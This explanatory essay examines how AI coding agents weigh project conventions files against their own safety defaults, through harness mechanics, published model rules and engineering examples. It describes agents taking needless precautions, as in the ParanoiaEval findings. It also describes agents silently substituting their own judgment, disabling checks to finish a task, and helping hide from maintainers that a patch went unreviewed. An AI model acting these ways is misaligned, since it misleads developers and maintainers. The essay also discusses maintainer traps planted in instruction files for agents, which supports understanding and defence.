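# When Coding Assistants Should Follow a Project's Conventions over Their Own Safety Defaults

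## Conventions files and the defaults they can override

Many software teams now keep a text file in their project with instructions for AI coding assistants, such as which command runs the tests, how to name a new module, and which libraries to avoid. Most of these instructions are harmless, but some contradict what the assistant would otherwise do to keep the code safe and reliable.

A team that runs a Python web service might have the line "no try/except in service code; let the process crash" in its conventions file. In Python, `try/except` catches an error so that the program can carry on. An assistant without other instructions tends to use it freely, for example by writing code that logs a failed database call and returns an empty result. The team may have a good reason to forbid this. If a separate supervisor program restarts any process that dies, a crash brings the service back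 in a clean state within seconds, while a suppressed error can leave it running for days on half-written data. But if nobody has set up a supervisor, the same rule means that one malformed request takes the service down until somebody notices.

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to finish a programming task. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives it instructions, files and tools, and runs the commands it requests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such systems and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It finds seven parts in every harness, one of which handles permissions. That part can stop a dangerous command from running, but the model has to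 decide whether a function should catch its errors.

A *conventions file* is a text file in a project that holds instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Researchers also call these instruction, context, configuration or memory files. A *house convention* is a rule or habit particular to one team or project. It may be written in the conventions file or visible only in the code, as when none of a project's two hundred source files catches an exception. A *safety default* is something an assistant does to keep code safe and reliable unless told otherwise, such as validating input, handling errors or checking permissions. The crash rule is a *deviation*, a deliberate departure from a general engineering rule. The supervisor is its *compensating control*, a protection elsewhere in the system that replaces the one the deviation removes.

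Project conventions differ in what they put at stake. Formatting rules, such as two-space indentation, change only how the code looks. Engineering rules determine how a team builds software. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) prints a sample file that asks for functional patterns "where possible" and for a newer JavaScript module system over an older one. An agent that would choose differently loses nothing by complying. Security and reliability rules determine whether a protection exists, and they can add or remove one. Anthropic's help page *Give Claude context* suggests including the line "all API routes need auth middleware", which means that every entry point to the service must check who is calling. That line agrees with the safety defaults, whereas the crash rule conflicts with them but looks like just another coding preference in a list.

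### How a file reaches the model

A model begins each session with no memory of the project, so any information about the project's conventions has to be supplied as text in its prompt. The harness determines where that text goes and how it is introduced.

Claude Code first collects the CLAUDE.md files in the directory where the developer started it and in every directory above. It joins them into one text, starting from the top of the file system, so the most local instructions come last. It loads files in subdirectories only when the agent opens something there. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends the collected text as a user message directly after the system prompt (the maker's own standing instructions). It also adds an introduction. A chapter titled *CLAUDE.md*, in an online book on Claude Code's source code, reproduces part of the wording and summarizes it as declaring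 that user instructions override the model's default behavior. But the introduction also seems to weaken that declaration. Automation Switch, a guide site, quotes a reminder in it that the context "may or may not be" relevant.

Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration". A team that needs a guarantee has to write a hook, a shell command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

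Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md file before the model receives it, and Anthropic recommends such comments for notes to human maintainers. If a team explains a rule like the crash rule in one of these comments ("the supervisor restarts us"), the agent sees only the prohibition unless it opens the file with its reading tool.

Codex CLI does much the same in a different format. Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that its prompt is a list of items, most of them messages with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest rank, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex puts the project's instructions in a message with the user role, before the request that the developer types. *Update user instruction message format (#6010)*, a change to the Codex source code, set the format of that message as a heading that identifies the text as AGENTS.md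 instructions for a particular directory, followed by the text between a pair of INSTRUCTIONS tags. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads from the project's root folder down to the current one and stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. A long root file can therefore use up the limit before Codex reaches the rules for the folder where the work is.

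Existing code reaches the model differently, through tool calls. To learn how a neighbouring module handles errors, for example, the model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt. In the request that Bolin shows, this result is a tool output with no role. So the harness presents a convention found only in the code as data, not as an instruction, though the model may well imitate it.

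Both harnesses give the conventions file the same role as the developer's typed request, so the role cannot settle a conflict between the two. Under the AGENTS.md format, the file nearest to the edited code overrides files higher up, and an explicit request in the chat overrides every file. A source change titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)* added this ranking to Codex's standing instructions as plain prose. Under those instructions, the model "must obey" any AGENTS.md whose scope includes a file it touches, more deeply nested files take precedence, and direct instructions from the system, the developer or the user take precedence over all of them. A developer who types "catch the timeout here" should therefore get a `try/except`, even if a conventions file contains a crash rule.

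Claude Code is looser about which conventions file takes precedence. It puts text from nearer files later in the prompt, but that text doesn't replace what came before. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

These provisions rank files against other files and against people, but they don't settle whether a rule in a file outranks the model's own safety defaults. "Must obey" and the override wording both favour the file. The makers' published rules limit how far a file can override those defaults, and so does the *instruction hierarchy*, the ranking a model learns in training of whose instructions take priority when sources conflict.

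Until recently, the tools also differed in which of the two filenames they read. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code, from version 2.1.277, reads AGENTS.md where no CLAUDE.md exists. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, objected that the format standardizes a filename but leaves each harness to define how it finds, combines and interprets the files. The objection is reasonable. Galstian (2026), in *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, describes a project opened in the code editor Zed, which uses the first matching filename on its list, in this case an older file, and skips the two that the team maintains. In Claude Code, a developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes switches off the team's AGENTS.md in their own sessions unless they change a setting. In both cases, a rule about authentication can be left out of the prompt without anyone having decided to remove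 it.

### How common the files are, and what is in them

Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted AGENTS.md files in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The number grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026, from roughly 20,000 to 1.4 million. The multiple is approximate because the early figure is a rounded one from archived copies of the format's website. About half the files, 719,000, sit at the top level of a project and the rest in subfolders. There were another 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. These totals include many small personal projects, so Sharma also checked the 100 GitHub projects with the most stars. By late November, 52 of them had a conventions file of some kind, including the Linux kernel. OpenAI's Codex project deleted its top-level file in September.

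*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 conventions files from 1,925 repositories and sorted their instructions into 16 types.

| Type of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues take the low figure for security to mean that guardrails are lacking, and that developers use the files to make agents functional but seldom to make the agents' code secure. In about six out of seven projects, the file contains nothing on security, so any protection in the agent's code must come from the safety defaults, the surrounding code or the request. The figure counts rules that require a protection together with rules that waive one. It probably also misses some of the rules that matter most here, since a reader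 sorting instructions by topic could easily put "no try/except in service code" under implementation details.

Much of the rest is clutter. dos Santos and colleagues examined the files of 100 popular repositories for "configuration smells," or signs of a badly kept file. They found that 62 repositories had rules that a formatter or other automatic checker already enforces, 42 had overlong files, and 35 had specialized instructions that most sessions never need. Contradictory instructions, another smell, tended to appear in the overlong files. A rule that affects reliability may thus sit between lines on import order and naming, with nothing to mark it as different.

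Nor is it always clear who put it there. A shared CLAUDE.md "grows the way any unowned config file does", according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*: every team appends its own instructions and nobody deletes any. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues saw the same pattern in the edit histories, frequent small additions and few removals. Agents increasingly write the rules as well. Both Claude Code and Codex can generate a first version of the file from the code they find, and Sharma found that agents had written 22% of the changes to these files in the most-starred projects between 1 October and 27 November 2026, up from 6% in the last quarter of 2025. (Both figures leave out one project with an unusually large number of such changes, and both are lower bounds, because they include only changes that declare an AI author.)

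A rule's *provenance* is who wrote it, when, and with what authority over the project. The engineer who designed the supervisor may have written the crash rule. It could also have come from an agent that turned one developer's passing correction into a permanent instruction, or from a colleague who left before the team moved to a system without a supervisor. In that last case the rule would be outdated, and Anthropic advises that outdated instructions are worse than none.

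### Two ways to be wrong

The model weighs the conventions file against the task, the code and the output of its tools, and, as Sharma points out, nothing in the agent checks that it has followed the file's rules. The agent can err by following a project convention it should have questioned or declined (*over-deference*) or by overriding one it should have followed (*under-deference*).

In the project with a supervisor, an agent that adds its usual `try/except` defers too little to the file (under-deference). The new code looks more careful than the code around it but makes the service worse. The failure no longer reaches the supervisor, an alarm that counts crashes doesn't go off, and the process keeps answering requests with corrupted state. Even if a reviewer catches the addition, somebody has to remove it and may have to do so again after the next session. In the project without a supervisor,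 an agent that follows the file defers too much (over-deference), and the first malformed request stops the service. If the rule concerns access checks or input validation, following it can expose the data of people outside the team.

Because both teams' files contain the same sentence, no fixed policy works for both. An agent fails the second team if it always follows the file and the first if it always keeps its defaults. To do better, it needs information that the sentence doesn't contain, most importantly whether a compensating control exists.

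*Disclosure* reduces the harm from either error. It means telling the developer, in the message they will read, that a rule shaped the code and what risk the rule carries. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, every turn ends with a message to the user, which is a natural place for this. But a developer who gets a warning about every house rule will soon stop reading the warnings.

The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A `try/except` in a project that has none stands out in review, and anyone who knows the rule can object. Code that follows a bad rule looks like the code around it, so a reviewer who works under the same rule has little reason to question it.

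## What AI developers' published rules say about project instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and Microsoft's draft code of conduct describe how each company wants its models to behave. A model can fall short of that description. OpenAI says in the Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) puts this caveat at the top of its advice to German companies.

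### The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions well enough to use judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version is built on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI places its ranking of instructions, the chain of command, under the first value.

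Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found this ranking "fundamentally unchanged". In the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the ranking has the following levels.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules |
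| Developer | A customer building an application on the model, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; explicit developer instructions, for a default |
| User | The person using the application, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; explicit user instructions, for a default |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own messages | Carries no weight as an instruction unless a higher level delegates some |

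"Developer" has a narrow meaning here. A programmer who runs Codex is a user in this scheme.

An instruction's authority level depends on the type of message that contains it, not on the name of the file it comes from. Codex puts AGENTS.md in a user message, so the file has the same authority as the programmer's typed request. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. The typed request therefore overrides the file, but only because it comes later.

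Codex's standing instructions, which rank above user messages, require the model to obey AGENTS.md files. This delegation gives the files authority they might otherwise lack, because only unquoted text counts as an instruction and a strict reader could treat the tags that Codex wraps around the file as quotation marks. The same requirement covers a file in a subfolder that the model opens itself, which would otherwise be only tool output.

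Under OpenAI's rules, ordinary source code can't instruct the model, because the model reads it as tool output, which has no authority. Code can still be evidence of what a team wants. If two hundred files contain no `try/except`, for example, the model can take that as a sign that the team prefers to let exceptions through. Such contextual cues are enough to override a guideline-level default, and OpenAI prefers to set as many defaults as possible at that level to avoid being paternalistic.

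Whether a project can override a safety default depends largely on the default's level. A project's existing code can override a guideline. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, and a conventions file can supply one. No file can override a root rule, but root rules mostly prohibit grave harms, and a rule about catching exceptions is not one of these.

Under the October 2025 text, an instruction also doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken, even if no higher rule forbids following it. In a project that has lost its supervisor, an agent that reads the deployment files and finds nothing that restarts the service has reason to suspect that the crash rule is mistaken. But suspicion is a low bar, and a model that treated every unusual rule as a probable mistake would also override most of the good ones.

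OpenAI addresses that danger more directly in the new version. In a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise consequences the person may have overlooked, and it may help them reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of their decision as their actual decision. In the crash-rule project, the agent would point out that it found no supervisor and leave the choice to the team. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and its own.

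The revision also has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says it covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz writes that the model should adapt to context, silently or naturally where it can, without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request. Adapting silently suits a preference for tabs, but it would be a poor default for a rule that removes a protection, because the programmer would never learn that the file had shaped the code.

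The other values favour disclosure in such a case. Newsroom America describes harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. A model could cite either value in favour of validating input, but the chain of command resolves conflicts between instructions. It seems the model should follow an explicit line in the conventions file and add a warning, unless a root or system rule supports the default.

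A principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which matters for coding agents, has moved from root to user level. Side effects include actions the agent may be unable to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message. At user level, an explicit instruction can relax the principle, and nothing in the ranking prevents that instruction from being in a conventions file. Mowshowitz regrets the move but relays an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it changes little in practice because users could already do much the same. A separate root rule still requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

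### The legitimate-business-reason test in Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as a document about character and virtue, and the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. The constitution does rank the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, with Anthropic first, then operators (businesses that build products on Claude), then users. But when an operator gives an odd instruction, Anthropic wants Claude to think about why somebody might have given it.

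Anthropic's published rules say Claude should generally follow a restrictive or unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee. If an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, the instruction may look out of context like withholding useful information, but a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to be predicting delays, and would follow it. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows, and should refuse some instructions whatever reason is given.

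The crash rule easily passes this test, which requires only that a good reason for the rule could exist. Letting a process die so that a supervisor can restart it is an established design, and a new engineer who found the rule would probably assume that a supervisor existed. But the rule passes just as easily in the project that has no supervisor, and many other engineering rules would pass too, because a good reason for them could exist. The test therefore works well to keep an assistant from deferring too little, but it prevents too much deference mainly when the potential harm is large enough to be obvious from the rule itself.

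The comparison with an employee also leaves out some of what makes new employees safe. They learn within weeks which rules matter, know who their manager is, and can ask a colleague. A coding agent starts every session without that experience and usually can't tell who wrote the line it is reading. But it can often inspect the deployment configuration faster than a new employee would. The analogy seems more useful here, since a conscientious new employee would follow the rule and also check what it relies on.

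It is also unclear whether a conventions file counts as an operator's instruction or a user's. Anthropic wrote the business-reason test for operators, and Claude gives users somewhat less latitude by default. Claude Code delivers the file in a user message, but in a company the file usually holds the employer's policy, which is closer to what an operator provides. Under the constitution, whether a party is an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, which doesn't settle how to classify a file that one group wrote and another person's software inserted. For most rules, the difference is too small to affect the outcome.

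Anthropic and OpenAI agree on how a model should treat text it comes across while working. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool output as information, not orders.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 adds a rule that when a task conflicts with a restriction, the model must fail the task rather than work around the rules. This is sensible for a coding agent, and quite demanding. If a team forbids new dependencies and a feature can't reasonably be built without one, the agent should stop and report this rather than paste a library's source code into the project under another name. OpenAI's revision contains a similar note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Neither provision helps when two rules conflict, because the agent still has to know whether to follow the conventions file or the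 safety default.

### Three project rules under the three documents

A conventions file might contain these lines:

- Use tabs instead of spaces.
- Do not validate input in internal functions.
- Switch off certificate checks in all network code.

The documents all support using tabs. An explicit user-level instruction overrides any formatting default the Spec might contain. KIberblick reports that OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that style follows users' preferences. Under the constitution, consistency is reason enough, and using tabs can't harm anyone. Microsoft's rule doesn't apply. The agent should use tabs and needn't mention it.

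The line about validation is harder. An internal function is one that only the project's own code calls. Suppose a shop's web page lets staff enter a discount. The code that receives the form checks that the number is between 0 and 100, and the internal function that applies the discount relies on that check. Repeating the check in every function adds clutter, and the copies can become inconsistent. The form check is the compensating control for leaving it out of the internal function. But if a colleague later adds a nightly job that passes discounts from a supplier's spreadsheet straight to the internal function, a discount mistyped as 500 will reach the order system unchecked.

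Under the Spec, the file's explicit instruction should prevail unless the agent has noticed the nightly job and suspects that the rule no longer fits. Under the constitution, a business reason for the rule is easy to imagine, and how much benefit of the doubt it gets depends on what the function handles. In both cases the agent should follow the rule in the function. The rule doesn't forbid a check in the nightly job, where the data enters, so the agent could propose one. Quietly adding validation to the internal function would be wrong under either document, because Anthropic asks Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't doing as asked, and OpenAI doesn't want the model to secretly substitute its own judgment.

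None of the three documents gives usable guidance on how hard the agent should look for the nightly job. OpenAI asks for attention to foreseeable consequences, but what an agent can foresee depends on how many files it opens. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command as also covering underspecified instructions, where an agent has to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. That description fits the situation well, but it doesn't specify how much investigation a one-line rule deserves.

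A certificate check confirms that a program has reached the server it meant to reach. Without it, anyone able to intercept the connection can pose as the server and read or alter everything sent, including passwords. In Python's widely used `requests` library, one argument, `verify=False`, switches the check off. Teams may want to do this because a test server uses a certificate that no recognized authority has signed, or because a company's network inspects traffic through a proxy with its own certificate. These reasons justify making an exception for the test server or adding the company's certificate to the list the program trusts, but not switching off the check everywhere.

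The constitution handles this line better than the Spec does. The plausible reasons for the rule would justify only a narrower one, and the rule puts customers at risk who never agreed to it, so Claude has good grounds to withhold the benefit of the doubt. Claude could leave the checks on, say so, and offer the narrower exception. Anthropic doesn't specify when this becomes the right response, but its guidance clearly leans toward it.

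Under the Spec, the answer depends on whether a root rule applies. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's description of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws, a change Mowshowitz considers bad. The change may help in this case, though whether code that leaves customers' data open to interception counts as exposing it can reasonably be argued either way. If it does count, no conventions file can authorize the line. If it doesn't, because the model only wrote the code and an attacker still has to intercept the traffic, the file's instruction is an explicit user-level one, and the model should warn the programmer and comply.

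Microsoft's rule is most useful in a related situation, where the project file contains no instruction to turn off certificate checks. If an agent tries to download a package and the certificate check fails, it should report the failure rather than turn off the check to finish the download. If the file does contain that instruction, the question is whether it is a rule or a workaround that somebody wrote down.

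Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its added examples have "overdetermined answers". Several principles support the same answer, so a reader or a model can't learn from the example which principle should take priority when they conflict. The tabs rule would be one such example, because it is consistent with strict obedience to files, with the business-reason test, and with indifference to formatting.

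Mowshowitz's criticism is persuasive for project rules. Two examples with the same crash rule, one in a project with a supervisor and one in a project without, would show a model much more than either example alone. Easy cases are still useful. They can show a model that tends to lecture people about their style guide that it should just use tabs, and obvious answers at both ends narrow the range in which it has to guess. Mowshowitz also bases the objection on reading the text, not on measuring models trained on it, and considers most of the line edits improvements. But easy examples don't settle the discount function case or many of the engineering rules that teams write down.

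### When the project and the user want different things

So far, the person running the agent and the people who wrote the file have been on the same team, but in open-source software they are often strangers. A contributor copies a project to their own machine, changes it with an agent's help and sends the change to the maintainers for review. The harness automatically loads the maintainers' AGENTS.md, just as it would load the contributor's own.

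In September 2026, two Linux projects used this to expose patches that no person had read (Churchill, 2026, *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*). At NetworkManager, which manages network connections, the maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer added a line requiring bots to include the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief, in any commit message, merge request description, review reply or other communication they generate. The project's automated checks then search submissions for the word.

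systemd, which starts and manages services on most major Linux distributions, has a project instruction file that tells an agent changing any source file to add this notice at the top of the README: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting." (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) If the line is still there when the patch arrives, the contributor evidently didn't review it. The instruction appeared in a release candidate and then in the final version 262 on 22 September. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) calls it a "rather unusual development safeguard".

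systemd had previously relied on asking. In version 260.1, systemd's *AGENTS.md* required contributors to disclose AI tools in their commit messages, for example with a "Co-developed-by" line naming Claude, and to review all AI output thoroughly. The contribution guidelines on systemd's website take a different line on credit: nobody may treat an AI tool as an author or co-author. An agent working from the older file could thus add exactly the kind of credit that the guidelines rule out. The guidelines also require contributors to understand their code and act as its full owner. Those who can't show that understanding lose the maintainers' trust and may be excluded from the project.

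In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes, the contributor using the agent is the user. The maintainers are outsiders with no authority of their own, although their text appears where the user's would. Churchill argues that an instruction file from somebody else's repository is untrusted input, like a web page or an email, and that an agent may follow its harmless guidance but must not let it expand the agent's permissions. That seems right for permissions, which a harness can enforce. A file with instructions to upload a password would reach the agent by the same route as the one about the README.

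The maintainers' wishes still matter. Someone who asks for a systemd patch presumably wants one that systemd will accept. The maintainers decide what to accept, so their rules are part of the task, just as a journal's formatting rules are part of writing an article for it. If the contributor hasn't mentioned the notice, the agent should therefore add it and say so in its final message. The trap will still catch contributors who read nothing, and those who read the message, review the patch and delete the line have done what the maintainers wanted.

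NetworkManager's instruction to put an obscure noun in every message is harder to recognize as legitimate than systemd's notice, which includes an explanation of its purpose. The instruction looks rather like an attack on the agent. The business-reason test still favours compliance, since the word harms nobody and a project might well want to mark machine-written text. Telling contributors about the word is riskier than disclosing systemd's notice, because they can then delete the word without reading the code.

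Now suppose the contributor types "leave out the README notice". That explicit request outranks the file. But maintainers will take a missing notice to mean that a person has reviewed the patch. If nobody has, the agent is helping to deceive them. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, which weighs fairly decisively against leaving the notice out. As Newsroom America describes it, the Spec's value of honesty concerns what the model itself knows and does, so it applies less directly.

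It is better for the agent to leave the notice in place and explain that the contributor is meant to remove it, which takes an honest contributor a few seconds. The NetworkManager case has a similar solution, since contributors who don't want the word in their messages can write the messages themselves.

Churchill goes too far in calling obedience to the instructions file the only thing one can truly rely on in a coding agent, and doesn't say how many patches either trap has caught. An agent trained to distrust instructions from strangers might well ignore both traps. The two projects would then lose a useful check because the agent followed security advice.

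## Google's ban on C++ exceptions and other departures with good reasons

Google forbids its C++ programmers from using exceptions, the language's built-in way of reporting errors. The ban contradicts the best-known general advice on C++, but an agent that ignored it would damage Google's code.

When a C++ function can't do its job, it can *throw* an exception. Execution leaves the function and goes back through its callers until it reaches one with a `catch` block for that kind of error. On the way, C++ destroys the local variables of each function that execution leaves, and their clean-up code closes files and releases memory. If no caller has a suitable `catch` block, the program ends. The older method is to return an error value, which every caller has to check and pass on. If a caller doesn't check it, the program carries on as if nothing had gone wrong.

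The C++ Core Guidelines, edited by the language's designer Bjarne Stroustrup and Herb Sutter, recommend throwing an exception whenever a function can't perform its task. The chapter *E Error handling* says this makes error handling "systematic, robust, and non-repetitive". It also advises teams to choose a strategy early, because a consistent one is hard to retrofit. Google would have had to retrofit exceptions to a very large amount of existing code.

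### Why Google bans exceptions

Google wrote the *Google C++ Style Guide* to keep a large codebase manageable. The guide bans exceptions, though it says their benefits generally outweigh their drawbacks, "especially in new projects". Most of Google's existing C++ code isn't prepared for exceptions, and one thrown in new code can escape into the old code that calls it. Converting the old code would be slow and error-prone, whereas Google considers error codes and assertions little burden. The reasons for the ban are practical, and the guide says Google would probably choose differently if it were starting afresh.

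Here is a function that loads a settings file, written first with exceptions and then in Google's style.

```cpp
// With exceptions
Config LoadConfig(const std::string& path) {
  std::ifstream file(path);
  if (!file) throw std::runtime_error("cannot open " + path);
  return Parse(file);
}

// Google's style: the return value holds a Config or an error
absl::StatusOr<Config> LoadConfig(const std::string& path) {
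  std::ifstream file(path);
  if (!file) return absl::NotFoundError("cannot open " + path);
  return Parse(file);
}
```

Neither version is safer by itself. The difference shows in the callers, such as this one from a server that reloads its settings while it runs:

```cpp
void Server::Reload(const std::string& path) {
  mutex_.lock();
  auto config = LoadConfig(path);
  if (config.ok()) config_ = *config;
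  mutex_.unlock();
}
```

The lock stops other threads from reading the settings halfway through a change. The code is correct as long as `LoadConfig` always returns. Suppose an assistant replaces the `NotFoundError` line with a `throw`, because that is what good C++ usually looks like. When the file is missing, execution leaves `Reload` before it reaches `unlock`. If no function further up the call stack catches the exception, the server stops. If one does, the server keeps running with the lock still held, and every thread that needs the settings waits forever.

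A team that expected exceptions would have used a lock object whose destructor releases the lock, a technique called RAII. The style guide lists the need for RAII and "different coding practices" among the drawbacks of exceptions. The assistant could rewrite `Reload` this way, but it would have to do the same for every function that calls `Reload` or `LoadConfig`, directly or indirectly.

Many projects that follow Google's rule also compile with exceptions disabled, so the compiler rejects the `throw` and the agent learns of the problem immediately. This helps unless the agent then enables exceptions to make the build pass.

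Google applies the ban to its open-source projects too, including new ones, because it wants to use them alongside its own code. A start-up that copies the rule into an empty project doesn't have that reason. It may have another, such as having to run on a device with very little memory, and the Core Guidelines provide for code that can't throw. According to Modernes C++, a site that teaches the language, they advise programmers in that situation to consider failing fast and to use error codes systematically. But if the start-up has no such constraint, the text of Google's guide favours exceptions.

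### Erlang, spacecraft software and passwords

Engineers at Ericsson developed the programming language Erlang in the 1980s for telephone exchanges. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, so a process that fails can't corrupt another's data. Programmers write code for the situations they expect and let the process crash in all others, an approach called "let it crash". A supervisor process gets a message when a worker crashes and starts a new one from a known state. If restarts happen too often (by default, more than one in five seconds), the supervisor shuts down its workers and then itself, and the supervisor above it handles the failure. Restarting fixes faults caused by rare timing or damaged state, and the limit prevents endless restarts when a fault recurs every time.

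Outside Erlang, Modernes C++ also describes restarting a program as often the fastest and easiest way to reach a safe state. But restarting works only if the failure reaches the supervisor, and an agent that wraps a worker in a catch-all handler prevents that. Erlang programmers declare their supervisors in the program's source code, so an agent can confirm that the compensating control exists by reading a file or two. In the Python service with the crash rule, the agent would have to look for it in the deployment configuration.

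Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and flies robotic spacecraft, wrote ten rules for safety-critical C code, published in 2006 as *The Power of 10*. The rules forbid recursion, where a function calls itself directly or through others, and allocating memory after the program has finished starting up. Programmers routinely use both techniques elsewhere, but Holzmann bans them so that tools can prove properties of the program before launch.

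Each function call in progress occupies some memory on the program's stack, and a program that overruns its stack fails. If *s(f)* is the memory that function *f* needs for itself, the most it can ever need, including everything it calls, is

*W(f) = s(f) + the largest W(g) among the functions g that f calls.*

Suppose the main loop needs 200 bytes of stack and calls a navigation function that needs 120, which calls a filter that needs 80. The worst case is 400 bytes, and a tool can calculate that without running the code. If the filter calls itself, the total depends on how many times it does so, which may depend on data from a sensor. One recursive function prevents this calculation for every function that calls it, directly or indirectly. An assistant asked to search a tree of commands would probably write a short recursive function, which could pass every test.

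The ban on requesting memory after startup works similarly. A program that reserves all its memory at the start can't run out halfway through a landing, and it avoids the unpredictable delays of searching for free memory. The ban is part of a strict standard. Holzmann's ten rules also require an average of at least two assertions per function and a check on every returned value, far more checking than most assistants would add by default.

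For passwords, the general advice was itself wrong. Organizations used to make people choose a new password every 60 or 90 days so that a stolen one would soon stop working. People responded by changing a digit at the end. In 2010, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old accounts at the University of North Carolina and found that a program given a user's earlier password could work out a later one within seconds in about 41% of cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised against forced periodic changes in 2017, and its 2025 revision prohibited them for systems that follow its guidelines. NIST still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

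A team whose conventions file contained "no password expiry" in 2015 was therefore right, against nearly every security checklist of the time. This case is awkward for an agent because the general advice itself is wrong, and the model may have learned it from thousands of documents that nobody has corrected. In the other examples, the agent can look for the old callers, the supervisor or the analysis tool that explains the convention.

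### Seven reasons that can justify a deviation

These cases show four reasons why a project's convention might go against general advice, and they also show that the advice itself may be out of date. Regulation and limited stakes are two more reasons, both common in ordinary projects. A reason justifies a convention only where the facts it depends on are true.

| Reason | Example of a rule | What has to be true |
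|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | No C++ exceptions | Existing callers can't handle them |
| Performance budget | No locks in the audio callback | The usual protection could miss a deadline |
| Protection elsewhere | Let the process crash | A supervisor restarts it |
| Verifiability | No recursion | A tool or reviewer relies on the restriction |
| Regulation | Never log the contents of a request | A law, contract or standard covers this data |
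| Limited stakes | No error handling in one-off scripts | Somebody watches the run and can repeat it |
| Outdated advice | No password expiry | Better evidence has replaced the advice |

An audio program that plays 48,000 samples a second in blocks of 128 has about 2.7 milliseconds to prepare each block. If it waits for a lock that another thread holds, it may miss that deadline, and the listener hears a click. An assistant that adds a lock for thread safety can cause these clicks, even though locking is good general advice. The team still needs thread safety, but has to get it by a method that never makes the audio thread wait.

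Regulation can make a project's conventions safer or less safe. A hospital's developers may forbid logging the contents of a failed request because those contents include patients' records, even though logging them would help find the fault. The payment card industry's security standard still requires password changes every 90 days in some systems where a password is the only thing protecting an account. A company bound by that standard may have to keep a rule that NIST considers harmful.

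*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arrived at an overlapping list by searching 18,922 recorded work sessions for moments when an agent took more precautions than the evidence called for. It sorted the 5,574 moments it found into 44 recurring situations, each defined by the fact that made the precaution unnecessary. These facts include an existing supervisor, an upstream validator and a disposable script. The largest group, with 17 situations, covers risks that the user had knowingly accepted, such as a change that breaks compatibility with older versions.

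Acceptance fits best under limited stakes, with one limit that the benchmark didn't need to cover. A team can accept a risk that it will bear itself, such as having to rerun a script, but not one that falls on customers who don't know about it. Acceptance therefore can't justify the earlier rule to switch off certificate checks.

These reasons are easy to assert, and some teams use the same arguments in their conventions files to justify removing checks that nothing else replaces. Industries such as car manufacturing require engineers to record why they set a safety rule aside, but most software teams write down their conventions without the reasons.

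### How often assistants add protection nobody needs

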